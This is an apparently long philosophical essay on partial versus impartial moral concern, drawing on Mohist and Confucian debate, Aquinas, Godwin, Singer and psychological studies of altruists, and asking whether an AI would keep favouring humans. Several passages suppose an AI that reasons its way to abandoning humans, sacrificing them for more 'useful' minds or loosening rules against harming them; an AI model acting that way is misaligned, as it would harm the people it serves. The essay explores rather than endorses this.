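Brys does not discuss gradation, but a capacity does not by itself favour anyone. A nurse who learned to dress wounds on her brothers can dress a stranger's wounds equally well. This may be the closest of the three accounts to what developers now produce, since they train AI systems to be helpful to humans, and much of the resulting skill would presumably work for other minds too. What counts as a kind action depends on the situation, which might include the fact that the hungry man is one's own father, but then his priority comes from a duty to one's father and not from the way kindness spreads.

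### The Mohist case for impartial care

Mozi was active in the late fifth and early fourth centuries BCE, before Mengzi. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Mozi*, he founded a disciplined community that sent experts in siege defence to help small states under attack. Its most famous doctrine was *jian'ai*, which translators translate as universal love, impartial concern or inclusive care.

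In the Chinese Text Project's *Universal Love III*, Mozi begins his argument for universal love by listing the world's calamities. Large states attack small ones and the strong oppress the weak, but he also includes fathers without affection and sons without filial piety. He traces them all to partiality. He argues that if people regarded other states and houses as they regard their own, nobody would attack them.

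Mozi then describes two men, one partial and one universal. The partial man thinks he can't possibly look after his friend as he looks after himself, or his friend's parents as his own, so he doesn't feed his friend when he is hungry or bury him when he dies. The universal man does look after them this way, and he feeds and buries his friend. Mozi says that nobody leaving for a war or a distant diplomatic mission, from which he may never return, would be foolish enough to entrust his parents, wife and children to the partial man. Even people who argue against universal love would choose the universal man, so their words contradict their actions.

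The argument has a point, but it offers too narrow a choice. Mozi's partial man neglects his friends altogether, whereas a Confucian would feed a hungry friend while loving his parents more. The argument also shows only what people want from others, and a cheat can want honest partners without contradicting himself.

A third weakness matters more for humans and AI. The universal friend looks after *this* traveller's family. A strictly impartial guardian would share the family's grain with the whole hungry city, and few travellers would choose him. If travellers could choose any kind of guardian, they would presumably prefer one who puts the entrusted family first. People deciding what kind of AI to rely on are in the traveller's position, so by Mozi's own test they would want one that was partial to humans.

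Mozi also answers the charge that universal love is unfilial. He says a filial son wants other people to love and benefit his parents, and the best way to bring this about is to love and benefit their parents first, because they will return the favour. This is an odd defence of impartiality, since the aim is still the good of one's own parents. It also relies on repayment, and humans may have little to offer a much more powerful AI.

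Other critics said that universal love was as impossible as carrying Mount Tai across a river. Mozi replied that ancient sage-kings had practised it, and that rulers can change people's habits within a generation. He gave the example of Lord Ling of Jing, who admired slender waists, so men in his state ate once a day until they needed a wall to lean on. Mozi thought that if rulers used rewards and punishments, people would take to universal love as naturally as water runs downhill. This is doubtful for people, but less so for AI systems, which developers shape by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest.

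Mengzi said that Mozi's doctrine amounted to denying one's father. Readers long thought this was fair, but many scholars now doubt it. In the Chinese Text Project's *Universal Love I*, fathers and sons are affectionate and filial in a world where everyone loves universally. According to *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*, a discussion of the philosopher Loy Hui-chieh's work, Loy argues that inclusive care never required equal obligations to everyone, or treating and feeling about everyone the same way. Lee (2023), in *Interstate Relational Ethics*, argues that the quarrel was mainly about relations between states. On Lee's account, Mengzi thought that one ruler would have to conquer the others to end the wars of the period, while the Mohists allowed states to fight only in self-defence.

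If these scholars are right, the Mohists kept special duties to parents and justified them by the good they do for everyone. A son should be filial because the world goes better when sons are filial. The family's place is secure as long as that claim is true. But an AI that put humans first for the same kind of reason would have little reason to continue if it found a better arrangement.

### Yi Zhi's compromise

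In passage 3A5, a Mohist called Yi Zhi asks to meet Mengzi, and the two argue through a go-between. Mohists wanted frugal funerals, yet Yi Zhi had buried his parents lavishly. Mengzi says Yi Zhi must therefore have treated them in a way he considered dishonourable. Yi Zhi replies with a Confucian saying, that the ancients acted towards others as though cradling a baby. He takes this to mean that love has no gradations, though its practice begins with one's parents.

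Yi Zhi's position is the hardest in the dispute to reconcile with the hope that humans would stay first. His parents come first in time and in practice, but he does not think they matter more. An AI with the same view would have learned concern from humans and might spend its early years helping them, but it would give a human's interests no more weight than anyone else's.

Equal love that begins with one's parents leads to different choices from graded love when there isn't enough for everyone. Suppose a man has one bowl of rice, and his mother and a stranger are both hungry. If he loves his mother more, he may give it to her even when the stranger is somewhat hungrier. If he loves them equally and only begins with his mother, he gives it to her when they are equally hungry, but to the stranger when the stranger is hungrier.

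Yi Zhi may have meant that he had a special obligation to his parents even though other people's parents were worth just as much. This stronger claim would explain the lavish funeral better than a rule about where to start.

Mengzi asks in reply whether Yi Zhi really believes that people love a neighbour's child as much as a brother's. Anyone would be alarmed to see a baby crawling towards a well, but Mengzi thinks Yi Zhi is generalising from a special case. He says Yi Zhi gives living things two roots when Heaven gives them only one. Mengzi then imagines how burial began. People once threw their dead parents into ditches. Some days later they passed by, saw that foxes and flies had been eating the bodies, and broke into a sweat. They went home for baskets and shovels to bury them. Because the sweat was spontaneous, Mengzi concludes that burial grew out of a feeling people already had. Yi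 Zhi concedes the point, at least in the version written by Mengzi's followers.

Scholars still dispute what the two roots are. Xie (2022), in *One or Two Roots?*, quotes the twelfth-century Confucian Zhu Xi, who took the single root to be one's own parents. In Zhu Xi's view, love extends from them to others in unequal degrees, so if Yi Zhi regards his parents as no different from passers-by, his rule of starting with them must come from somewhere else. Xie also quotes a modern scholar who suggests that Yi Zhi was taking guidance both from his heart and from a doctrine unconnected with it. *Normative Theory in the Mencius*, a post on a blog about Chinese philosophy, similarly takes Mengzi to be objecting that Mohists held both particular and universal attitudes. Xie compares Yi Zhi's trouble to that of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who could not reconcile each person's reasons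 to pursue his own good with the reasons to promote everyone's.

An AI trained on human writing could easily be in Yi Zhi's position, because that writing describes many people who put their families first and also contains the arguments for impartiality. If the AI noticed the conflict and tried to remove it, it might give up either side. Mengzi expected Yi Zhi's feelings to prevail over the doctrine, but he could appeal to feelings they shared as sons, and an AI may have nothing as strong.

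Mengzi's case is not conclusive for humans either. Psychologists have surveyed people, including some Chinese participants, about how they rank kin and strangers, but an impartialist such as Mozi or Peter Singer can reply that what people feel does not settle what they should do. Mengzi also seems to have a second root of his own. Elsewhere he describes the alarm people feel when they see a child about to fall into a well, which has nothing to do with knowing the child's parents, and the king who pitied the ox had no tie to it. If concern for strangers can start without the family, putting family first needs a better defence than the claim that all love grew from it.

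### The order of charity

Christian thinkers have had much the same dispute. In the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argues that charity, the love of God and neighbour, puts God first and ranks other people by two measures. Someone who is closer to God deserves the greater good, but we rightly love our own relatives more intensely. The two measures can conflict even within a family, since a father has the higher claim as the source of our life, while our children are closer to us.

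Aquinas limits the priority of kin. He says we should help a stranger in extreme need before our own father if our father's need is less urgent. He also thinks that in heaven, the blessed will love most whoever is nearest to God, because nobody there will depend on relatives for provision. Family ties will still be a reason for love, but a much weaker one. So on his view, kin can lose their priority and still be loved once people no longer depend on them.

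In January 2025 J. D. Vance, the US vice president and a Catholic, invoked this tradition to defend his government's immigration policy. He told Fox News that Christians love their family first, then their neighbours, their community and their fellow citizens, and after that can turn to the rest of the world. When critics objected, he told them to look up *ordo amoris* ("the order of love") and asked, much as Mengzi had asked Yi Zhi, whether anyone really thinks he has the same duties to a distant stranger as to his own children.

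Pope Francis responded on 10 February in a letter to the bishops of the United States that criticised the mass deportation programme without naming Vance. He wrote that Christian love is not "a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually extends to other people. He told readers to look for the true order of love in the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger whom others have passed by.

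Vance was right that Aquinas taught an order of love in which relatives rank high. But Aquinas would have helped a stranger in mortal danger before making everyone nearer comfortable, and on that point he is closer to Francis. This exception for extreme need could work for or against humans. An AI that followed it would have to help humans whose lives were at stake, even if it regarded them as strangers, but it would also have to leave them for other minds in greater danger.

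## How people with wide moral concern rate family and strangers

Mengzi asked Yi Zhi whether anyone really loves a neighbour's child as much as a brother's. The question implies a claim about people that psychologists can test, and they have since put versions of the question to thousands of people. Some of those people care about strangers far more than most of us do, such as those who gave a kidney to someone they had never met. They are a better test of whether people still put family first as their concern widens, because most of us have never widened ours that far.

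### Two ways to measure concern

The Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston and colleagues published in 2016, measures how far someone's moral circle reaches and how much its members count. People sort a list that might include a family member, a refugee and a murderer into four zones. They put someone in the inner circle, which scores 3, if they think that person deserves the highest concern and feel personally responsible for that person's welfare. The outer circle scores 2, the fringes 1, and anywhere outside the moral boundary 0.

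Raters can place any number of people in the inner circle, so a person can move strangers inwards without moving her mother out. But the highest score is 3, so a woman who would die for her mother and merely thinks highly of charity workers might give both the top score. The inner circle also combines how much someone matters with how responsible the rater feels. A rater who thinks that all children matter equally, but that she is responsible only for her own, cannot record both views.

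Social discounting measures what people would give up for others. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them. Person 1 is their closest friend or relative, and person 100 is someone they might recognise without knowing the name. They then choose, for example, between $155 for themselves alone and $75 each for themselves and person 10. By varying the first sum, researchers find the point at which a participant switches from keeping to sharing, and so how much she will give up. People in many cultures give up less as the distance grows, and the decline roughly follows a hyperbola:

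v = V0 / (1 + kN)

Here v is the amount someone gives up for a person at social distance N, V0 is the amount before any discount for distance, and k is how steeply the amount falls as N grows. If k were 0, person 100 would get as much as person 1.

Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists*, fitted this formula to the choices of 275 people. Of these, 217 had done something rare and costly for others, such as giving an organ, rescuing someone at great risk or doing humanitarian work abroad. The other 58 were controls, ordinary adults who had done none of these things. The researchers counted distance from the closest person, so N is 0 for person 1 and 99 for person 100. V0 came out at $85.50. The discount rate k works out at about 0.061 for controls and 0.016 for people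 who had given a kidney to a stranger, which gives these amounts:

| Person on the list | Controls (k = 0.061) | Gave a kidney to a stranger (k = 0.016) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $85.50 | $85.50 |
| 10 | $55 | $75 |
| 100 | $12 | $33 |

On these figures, kidney donors still put the closest person first, but by a much smaller margin than controls do. A donor gives up about two and a half times as much for the closest person as for person 100, while a control gives up about seven times as much. The dollar amounts are for the model's baseline, a man in the control group, and they change with age and sex, but the donors' k is about a quarter of the controls' whatever the baseline.

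The equal sums for person 1 in the top row of the table are an assumption of the model, because Rhoads and colleagues let the groups differ in how steeply they discounted but not in V0. The task also capped sacrifices at $85, and most people would give up far more than that for a spouse or child. The results therefore show that donors value distant people more than controls do, but are little evidence of how much either group values the people at the top of the list. The money was also hypothetical, though earlier work found similar patterns with real payments.

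Liver donors, aid workers and kidney donors, whether they gave to a stranger or to a particular person, discounted less than controls. Heroic rescuers and bone marrow donors did not differ reliably from controls.

### Organ donors and effective altruists

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, gave the Moral Expansiveness Scale to 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, and 176 controls from the general population. Effective altruists belong to a movement committed to helping people impartially and doing as much good as possible with what they give. The researchers found them through the movement's own channels, such as its online forum and the philosopher Peter Singer's Twitter account. All of the organ donors had given a kidney, and eight had given something else as well.

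The organ donors' concern for friends and family did not differ significantly from the controls', while the effective altruists expressed less than either of the other groups. Both kinds of altruist expressed more concern than controls for every other category of human, from members of their own group and people they revered to stigmatised people, outsiders and villains. They also expressed more concern for animals with rich mental lives, and the effective altruists expressed more for simpler animals too. The three groups did not differ in their concern for plants or natural environments.

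Both groups of altruists rated family above everyone else, but by a smaller margin than controls did. Organ donors rated family about the same as controls did, but rated other people higher. Effective altruists also rated other people higher, and they rated family lower.

This does not show whether the effective altruists still put family first, since they could rate family lower than other people do and still rate it above everyone else. For example, if controls gave family 2.9 and foreigners 1.6 (invented numbers), effective altruists might have given them 2.6 and 2.3, which keeps family first, or 2.5 and 2.5, which makes them equal. Either would fit the differences between the groups. The result for organ donors is also somewhat uncertain, because with only 65 of them, a modest drop in concern for family could easily have gone unnoticed.

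On questionnaires about moral values, the effective altruists valued loyalty to family less than both other groups did. They were also more willing to accept harming a few people to benefit many, by about one standard deviation compared with controls and slightly more compared with organ donors. A priority for humans could take the form of a rule against harming them, and an AI that widened its concern the way effective altruists have might be readier to make exceptions to that rule. Law and colleagues note, however, that some effective altruists may have been expressing a philosophical identity and would never act on those answers.

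Effective altruists, the group most committed to impartiality, also valued reciprocity less than the other groups did. Reciprocity is relevant to AI because if an AI owed its makers anything, part of the reason would presumably be that they had benefited it. Organ donors had also widened their concern, but they did not differ from controls in how much they valued reciprocity.

Loyalty had a more complicated role than the researchers expected. Among effective altruists and controls, people who valued family loyalty more were less inclined to help distant people impartially on some of the measures. Among organ donors, there was only a weak tendency for those who valued it more to volunteer less. But in all three samples, people who valued loyalty to their *group* were more favourable to impartial helping, after the researchers controlled for family loyalty and the other values. One explanation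 Law and colleagues offer is that altruists may think of their group as something like humanity or everyone in need. If so, loyalty would not tie concern to an original group, and an AI that saw all minds as its group could be very loyal to it without favouring humans.

An earlier study also suggests that organ donors' wider concern does not come at the expense of people close to them. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 58 controls. The donors cared more about preventing harm and agreed more with impartial beneficence, the principle of doing the most good regardless of who benefits. They did not differ from controls in loyalty to their own group or in how much they valued the welfare of people they see often.

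Amormino and colleagues conclude that donors have a wider circle of concern but no weaker obligations to their own group. That conclusion is stronger than the data support. They asked about loyalty in general and did not ask donors to rate their families. Their estimate for loyalty was also so imprecise that donors could be considerably less loyal than controls, or considerably more. In the later study by Law and colleagues, organ donors scored lower than controls on a similar loyalty scale.

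Donors' own answers could reflect what they would like to be true. Their partners may be more reliable, since they have less reason to flatter the donors. In 2024 Amormino, Kagel, Li and Marsh published a study of impartial altruists' close relationships, in which the partners did not report that the relationships were any worse.

### Feeling close to all of humanity

These altruists are very unusual, but concern for strangers also varies a good deal among ordinary people. Researchers have studied whether those with more of it care less about their families.

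*People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in China. The Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong compared relationships there to the ripples from a stone thrown into a lake, with the self at the centre, and the researchers connect this to the Confucian idea of graded love. In the first study, 301 adults with an average age of 25 placed 18 kinds of people in the four rings.

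The ratings fell into four layers, much as they do in America. Family members and close friends averaged 2.86 out of 3. The second layer averaged 2.23 and included fellow citizens, co-workers and, perhaps surprisingly, a partner or spouse. The third averaged 1.57 and included foreigners, refugees and people with a mental illness. Murderers, terrorists and child molesters averaged 0.18.

Participants also said how close they felt to people anywhere in the world. Those who felt closer gave higher ratings to people in the third layer (a correlation of 0.38) but rated family and close friends about the same as other participants did (0.04). The gap between the two layers was therefore smaller for them, entirely because they rated the third layer higher.

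Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that identifying with humanity increases a person's total concern without reducing their concern for those close to them. The result is some evidence for this, because family ratings had plenty of room to fall and did not. But the average was 2.86 out of 3, so most participants had given their families the top score, and a scale that coarse would miss many changes. Someone who used to care about her mother ten times as much as about anyone else, and now cares twice as much, would give her a 3 both times.

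In the third study, the researchers showed 76 participants a picture of the Earth with a text about the human family and asked how they would uphold that family. Another 75 saw a blank picture and answered a question about the colour white. The first group then identified more strongly with humanity, and the gap between their ratings of close and distant people was smaller (1.20 points, compared with 1.58 in the second group). This is the only experiment among these studies, so it is the best evidence that identifying with humanity causes the gap to shrink.

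However, Zhao and colleagues report only the gap between family and strangers, which could have narrowed because ratings of strangers rose, ratings of family fell, or both. Participants had also just explained how they would uphold the human family, so they may have chosen answers consistent with that. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may not have lasted.

The fourth study, a survey of 297 people, found an exception. Among participants who said they often try to see things from other people's point of view, those who identified more with humanity distinguished just as much between close and distant people as those who identified less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who are good at taking others' perspectives may also understand why families have a special claim. However, the perspective-taking measure looks unreliable, because its scores were very closely related to scores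 for panicking in emergencies, which is supposed to be a separate trait.

*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) found that liberals, the group with wider moral concern, reported noticeably more love for all other people than conservatives did, and almost as much love for their families. Among some 3,400 people, the correlation between being liberal and loving all others was 0.20. Conservatives reported slightly more love for their families and slightly less for their friends, but both correlations were 0.065 in size, which the researchers call exceedingly small.

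The difference was much larger for countries. In samples of about 13,000 people, conservatism correlated at 0.46 with nationalism and −0.41 with universalism, a value that covers concern for everyone's welfare. The scales differ, so the comparison with family is rough, but people with wide concern seem to discount their nation far more readily than their family. That may matter for humans. Humanity resembles a nation more than a family in that it has more than eight billion members, most of whom an AI would never deal with.

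Waytz and colleagues connect their findings to a historical change, quoting Christian Welzel, a leading researcher on the World Values Survey, who argues that people's solidarity extends beyond their own group as threats to their survival fade. Where life is precarious, people depend on those close to them and value them more as a result. Aquinas expected something similar in heaven, where nobody would need relatives to provide for them. An AI that never depended on humans in this way would lack one of people's reasons for keeping local ties, but it would also lack the threats that narrow people's concern.

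### When concern has a budget

People give up nothing when they rate someone highly, so all of these results look better for family than they might be in practice. Suppose a woman has $600 a year to give away and divides it in proportion to how she rates three people. She rates her mother 3, a neighbour 2 and a foreigner 1, so they get $300, $200 and $100. She then decides that the foreigner deserves a 3 as well. Her mother's rating has not changed, but the money now divides into $225, $150 and $225, so her mother gets a quarter less. If there are ten foreigners rated 3 instead of one, her mother gets about $51. Her mother is still joint first in a sense, because no one on the list gets more than she does.

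Few people divide their money like this. Many would cover their mother's needs first and give strangers some of what was left, so wider concern would take nothing from her until money was short. The ratings don't show which rule a person follows. Zhao and colleagues' free ratings therefore cannot show that people can simply have more concern overall, because participants never had to take anything from one person to give to another.

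Social discounting tasks measure how much of their own money participants would give up for others. Someone who would give up $85 for her brother and $85 for person 100 is generous to both, but we can't tell from this what she would do if only one of them could have the money.

Waytz and colleagues came closer to measuring shares by asking people to allocate moral concern among humans and other things. In one study, participants could give out different total amounts. Liberals and conservatives did not differ reliably in that total or in the amount they gave to humans, but liberals gave humans a slightly smaller proportion of their total. The difference in proportion was larger in a companion study. An AI with wide concern could likewise care about humans as much as an AI with narrower concern and still devote a smaller share of its effort to them.

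Law and colleagues cite *What we owe to family* (2020), by McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, as evidence that people often think it wrong to help distant strangers when someone closer loses out. *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017), by Hughes, reports that people see those who act impartially as less moral than those who favour someone close to them. When helping a stranger takes nothing from anyone close, people tend to see the helper as especially trustworthy and admirable.

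Most people approve of wide moral concern when it adds to what someone does for her family and disapprove when it replaces that care. An AI that learned this attitude from human writing would consider it good to help strangers as long as those closest to it don't go without, but it would still have to work out who those are.

### Does it matter how concern widens?

The studies suggest that whether people with wide moral concern value family less depends on how their concern widened. Organ donors seem to act largely on feeling. Amormino and colleagues describe interviews in which donors called the decision "an instant no-brainer" and rarely mentioned explicit moral reasoning. Their concern for family looks much like anyone else's. The Chinese participants who felt close to all of humanity also cared about their families as much as other participants did. Effective altruists, who are committed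 to a principle of impartiality, rated their families lower.

Someone who believes closeness should make no difference has to apply that principle to their own mother, but someone who feels sympathy for strangers can do so without caring any less about her. An AI that came to care about animals and digital minds because consistency required it would resemble an effective altruist guided by principle more than an organ donor moved by sympathy.

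But organ donors also agreed with impartial beneficence more than controls did in both studies, and Amormino and colleagues got the same result after removing a question about whether people ought to give away a kidney. Another item on the scale is that people should not favour the well-being of those who are especially close to them. Either donors agree with this less firmly than effective altruists do, or they agree with it in general but make an exception for people close to them. It is also unclear whether donors feel more empathy than other people. The altruists whom Rhoads and colleagues studied, many of them kidney donors, reported similar levels of empathy to controls, but Law and colleagues cite a preprint suggesting that organ donors do have a heightened capacity for empathy.

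People who never felt especially close to their families would find impartiality easier to accept and might join a movement that praises it, so the principle might also be an effect of weaker family ties and not their cause. People whose families object strongly to an organ donation may never go through with it, which would leave a sample of donors who get on well with their relatives. The effective altruists were also mostly men and the organ donors mostly women, so sex may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

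Effective altruists also know what their philosophy implies about family, and may answer accordingly. Law and colleagues' study gives some reason to suspect that their answers are more impartial than their conduct. Participants chose between charities, and one of their choices, picked at random, decided where a real dollar went. Effective altruists who agreed more strongly with impartial beneficence were no more likely to choose the charity that did more good, though those with wider moral circles were. If agreeing with the principle didn't predict where people gave a dollar, it may not predict how they treat their children either. A father might give his son a 2 on a questionnaire and still run into a burning house for him. But this is little reassurance about AI, which might well apply its principles more consistently than people do.

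None of these studies follows the same people while they reflect on their values. Some compare people who have already widened their concern with people who have not, and others measure the effect of a picture and a short text minutes after people have seen them. Rhoads and colleagues explain that to study their altruists properly, they would have to test hundreds of thousands or even millions of people and then wait ten years or more for a few of them to do something extraordinary.

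It would be easier to study reflection itself. Researchers could ask people to rate their families and to choose between relatives and strangers, then ask them again after they had spent some months considering the arguments for and against impartiality. That would show whether people rate family lower after the arguments persuade them, or whether those who are persuaded already rated family lower. Among these researchers, Amormino and colleagues came closest to observing someone before the change, though by accident. One person they had recruited as a control later gave a kidney to a stranger, and they counted that person among the donors.

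## Whether partiality to one's own can be justified on reflection

Surveys can show that effective altruists rate their families lower than other people do, but not whether they should. Someone who thinks hard about favouring their family will want to know whether they have a good reason to continue, and so might an AI that favours humans. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a good reason, and those who defend partiality give different reasons, which don't all extend to the same people.

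### The challenge to partiality

In 1793 William Godwin, an English philosopher and early anarchist, described what became known as the fire case. A palace is burning, and a rescuer can save only one of two people. One is Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write *Télémaque*, a book Godwin thought would benefit thousands. The other is a chambermaid who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* recounts, is the rescuer's mother. Godwin thought the rescuer should save the archbishop because he was worth more to humanity. He asked what magic in the pronoun "my" could change the answer.

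Godwin argued that a mother has no special claim on her child and that people who can do more good should come first. Someone who accepted only the first point could toss a coin to decide whom to save from a fire. An AI that accepted both might leave humans in the fire to save a more useful mind.

Godwin's answer shocked many of his contemporaries. *Outsiders* (Singer, 2004) describes a sermon in which the clergyman Samuel Parr objected that people's strongest and most lasting passions are for those close to them, and that morality should not demand what people cannot give. Godwin later made some room for feelings such as love of one's parents, perhaps under the influence of his wife, Mary Wollstonecraft. Parr's objection is weaker for an AI, because its developers have some control over what it cares about.

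*The Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1981) bases its case for impartiality on the fact that people who live together have to justify their conduct to one another. Someone who wants the largest share of the food won't persuade the others by saying that he would enjoy it. He needs a reason that doesn't depend on his being the one who benefits. Custom supplies such reasons until people learn about other societies and see that their own customs are only one possible system. Singer thinks they can then settle disputes by taking this disinterested reasoning further, so that they give equal weight to the interests of everyone a decision affects.

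Suppose Singer has arranged to have dinner with three friends when his father phones to say he is ill in bed. To decide impartially, Singer imagines living each of the five lives in turn, including his own, and asks which decision he would prefer. His father's disappointment would probably outweigh the friends' mild regrets and Singer's loss of a pleasant evening, so Singer should visit him, but only because his father has more at stake. If the friends had more at stake, Singer should have dinner with them, and it would make no difference that the sick man was his father.

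Singer concedes that a different principle, that everyone ought to pursue his or her own interests, is equally disinterested and doesn't contradict itself. But he objects that no group of rational beings would have a reason to adopt it, since it takes no account of what would happen to them if they did. The principle that everyone should put their own family first is just as disinterested and much less dangerous, so a group might well adopt it. But if they did so because it worked out well for everyone, their underlying principle would be impartial.

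Singer expects the standards of rational, social beings anywhere, even in a remote galaxy, to tend towards impartiality, though the constraints on this tendency could be stronger or weaker than they are among humans. If he is right, AI systems that reason together about how to live would tend that way too. However, his argument is about the morality a group would choose, and he treats what is rational for an individual as a separate question. An AI powerful enough not to need anyone's agreement would be under less of the pressure that starts the move towards impartiality.

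In *Outsiders* Singer also gives a historical reason to distrust intuitions about partiality. Many people have found it obvious that they owed more to members of their own race or religion, and few moral philosophers now agree, so the strength of an intuition can't be enough to justify it. Partiality to humans is open to the same suspicion. Singer quotes Lewis Petrinovich, who lists "species" beside children, kin and neighbours as a moral boundary that biology has set. Anyone who defends partiality has to explain why it is right to favour one's daughter but wrong to favour one's race, and an AI that favoured humans would need a similar explanation.

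### Projects, relationships and individuals

Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, distinguishes permissible partiality from required partiality. Someone may spend Saturday with a friend even when she could do more good at a soup kitchen, but a mother must feed her own child. If an AI were only permitted to favour humans, it would do nothing wrong by treating them like anyone else.

Suppose a woman drives 200 miles to visit her mother in hospital. Her reason might be that being a good daughter is central to the life she has chosen, that she and her mother have a relationship worth honouring, or that her mother matters and is frightened and lonely. Philosophers have developed each of these explanations into a theory of partiality.

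Bernard Williams used the term "ground projects" for the commitments that give a person's life its meaning and partly make her who she is. He argued that people need such commitments to have any reason to go on living, so it is unreasonable to ask someone to abandon them whenever doing so would be slightly better for the world. He also thought that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger has "one thought too many" if he stops to check that morality permits him to save his wife.

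The main objection to Williams's account is that people can give up their projects. A man whose project is playing the drums may play when he could be doing something more useful, but he may also sell the drums, whereas a father who loses interest in raising his daughter does something wrong. Some defenders reply that personal relationships are joint projects, which can create duties to the other participants. Others accept that projects only give permissions, and look for another source of duties.

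Samuel Scheffler and Niko Kolodny think relationships themselves give people reasons to act. Scheffler argues that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly consists in seeing the friend's needs as reasons to act that one wouldn't otherwise have. If someone said she valued a friendship but saw no more reason to help her friend than to help anyone else, we would doubt that she valued it as a friendship. To give up all such reasons, she would have to stop valuing her relationships in the ordinary way.

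Scheffler links these duties to relationships that people have good reason to value, whether or not they value them. A neglectful father therefore still has duties to his child, while someone trapped in a degrading relationship may have no duty to preserve it. This also helps with Singer's question about race, because sharing a race is not usually a relationship. Kolodny, who treats love as a way of valuing a relationship, can explain why parents don't transfer their love to a cleverer child. An AI that valued humans for their qualities could find other minds with more of those qualities, but it would not have the history with them that it has with humans.

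Simon Keller objects that this theory directs attention to the wrong thing. The woman at the hospital is probably thinking about her mother, not their relationship. Kolodny can reply that the relationship explains why she has a special reason, while her mother remains the person she cares about.

Keller himself thinks the reason comes from the individual's value. The relationship is an enabling condition, which lets a mother's value give her daughter a special reason to act. Similarly, a patient's infection is the doctor's reason to prescribe an antibiotic. The doctor's licence isn't a further reason, but a bystander without one has no reason to write a prescription. Keller's best argument is that his theory matches what people have in mind when they care for those close to them. He thinks it would be depressing if we were systematically wrong about our reasons for caring for them.

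Strangers have the same value as the people close to me, which is a problem for Keller. If a person's value gives me reasons only when we have a relationship, strangers seem to have no claim on me, and most defenders of partiality don't want to go that far. Some philosophers therefore combine the theories, holding that everyone's value gives me some reason to help and that a relationship makes that reason stronger. An AI that reasoned this way would give extra weight to the humans it had a relationship with, but a large enough number of other minds could still outweigh them.

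Philosophers also disagree about which relationships create special duties. *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love* (2023) defends the view that only loving relationships create special duties that do not come from more general ones. A loving relationship between two capable adults requires that each has more than a trivial desire to promote the other's interests and to respect the other's core values. The article's main example is Xander, who has two identical cars. He promises one to his wife and the other to his building contractor, who have equally important meetings the next day, and then a thief takes one of the cars. Xander can excuse himself to the contractor by explaining that his wife needs the remaining car, but he can't excuse himself to his wife by saying that the contractor needs it. Since he made the same promise to both, the marriage itself seems to strengthen his duty to his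 wife.

Partiality also affects how we may treat outsiders. Lange notes that people commonly accept a lower threshold for harming a stranger when the harm would give their own child a badly needed benefit, and a higher threshold for harming their child. The higher threshold is perhaps the part of partiality most useful to humans, since it would make an AI reluctant to sacrifice them for the greater good. The lower threshold is more worrying. *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love* describes a film in which a man helps his best friend hide the body of someone the friend has accidentally killed, and then lies to the dead man's family. According to the article, he did something seriously wrong but did not fail as a friend. An AI that was loyal to its developers in this way would be dangerous to other people.

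### When special duties share out general ones

Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, can also defend putting family first. They can treat special duties as a practical way to meet duties owed to everyone. Robert Goodin has developed an account of this kind, partly with Philip Pettit. On his view, making particular agents responsible for particular people ensures that general duties are met. For example, a crowded beach is safer with a lifeguard than with a hundred swimmers who each assume that someone else will help.

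Imagine a hospital with ten doctors and a hundred patients. Each patient needs ten minutes of treatment a day, and a doctor needs another thirty minutes to learn a new patient's case. A doctor who keeps the same ten patients spends 100 minutes a day on them once she knows their cases. If she sees ten new patients every day, she spends 400. The patients do much better when each doctor looks after her own, although every patient matters equally.

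Other utilitarian defences rely on human psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sidgwick argued that people whose natural affections were stifled would have little from which to develop a wider benevolence. John Stuart Mill observed that few things hurt more than being let down in an hour of need by someone we habitually relied on. Mill's point gives utilitarians an answer to the case of Xander, whose wife probably relies on him more than the contractor does.

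Singer adds the example of the early kibbutzim, socialist collectives in Israel. Some of the more radical ones raised all their children together and disapproved of parents who showed special love for their own, but mothers sneaked into the children's house at night to kiss their sleeping children, and presumably felt guilty about it. Since children also tend to do better with loving parents than with paid staff, Singer thinks there is a good impartial reason to let parents favour their own children. He supports this partiality only as far as these benefits require.

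Singer answers Williams similarly, with a distinction from the philosopher R. M. Hare. In everyday life people should act on good moral habits, and they should ask only in calmer moments whether those habits produce the most good. The woman driving to the hospital needn't think about overall well-being. But if nobody ever thinks about it, people can't tell which loyalties to keep and which to oppose, such as racial loyalty. Singer calls this having "one thought too few".

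These defences have the same weakness as the defence of filial duty that some scholars attribute to the Mohists. If a duty is only a means of helping everyone, it lapses when the agent can do more good another way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if I can give my friend x units of good or a stranger x + 1, and there are no other long-term effects, a consequentialist should help the stranger. In the hospital, a machine that could read any patient's history in a second would have no reason to keep to ten patients of its own, and should go to whoever needs it most.

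A very powerful AI might be in the machine's position towards the whole world. It might know strangers as well as it knew its users, and be able to reach them as easily. It would have no parental instincts to suppress, unless developers had given it something similar. The reasons that make partiality efficient for people would then mostly disappear. Humans would still suffer if an AI they had relied on for years abandoned them, but a utilitarian AI would treat that as only one harm to weigh against the good it could do elsewhere.

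Goodin has also argued that special responsibilities come from other people's vulnerability to our actions. This reason would grow stronger as an AI became more powerful, since more people would depend on what it did. But animals and digital minds would depend on it too, and vulnerability alone gives no reason to help a dependent human before a dependent digital mind.

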